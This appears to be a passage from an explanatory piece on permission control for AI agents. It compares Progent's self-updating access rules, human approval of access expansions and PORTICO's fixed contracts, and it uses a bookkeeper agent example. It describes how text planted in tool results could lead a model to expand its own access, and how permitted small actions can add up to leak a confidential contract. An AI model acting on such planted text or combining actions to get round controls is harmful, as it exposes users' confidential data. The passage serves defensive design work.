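A model that can give itself more access can also do so on an attacker's behalf. The outside assessment of Progent, which apparently covered an earlier version, raised this concern about rules that a model updates after reading a tool's results. The solver now detects every update that expands access, but it can't determine whether the expansion is justified.

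Asking a person to approve each request for wider access works only if that person examines the request. In Shi and colleagues' tests of Progent, 6% of rule updates would have widened access, so a person would see far fewer prompts than with an ordinary programming agent. Fewer prompts may help, but people can still approve a dangerous one. Progent can also refuse all expansions automatically. This was its most secure automatic setting, but an agent that needs wider access to finish its task will have to stop.

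PORTICO's approach seems safer for routine work. The agent can request only access that the contract already lists, so an attacker can't use planted text to add a new permission. A person makes the difficult decision about what access to allow before the task starts, when no attacker's text is in view. The drawback is that someone has to anticipate what the agent will need.

Rules about single permissions don't cover a series of small actions that are each harmless but damaging together. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation and list limiting such accumulated effects among the main unsolved problems. Limiting the number of actions helps in simple cases, which is why the invoice policy allows only one email per task. But such a limit can't detect when several permitted reports, sent over a month, together reveal a confidential contract.

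The bookkeeper's agent will sometimes need an exception, such as when the finance manager is on holiday and a deputy needs the summary. The agent should report that it can't send the email and stop there. An administrator can then add the deputy's address at both the call check and the email service, set to expire when the holiday ends.
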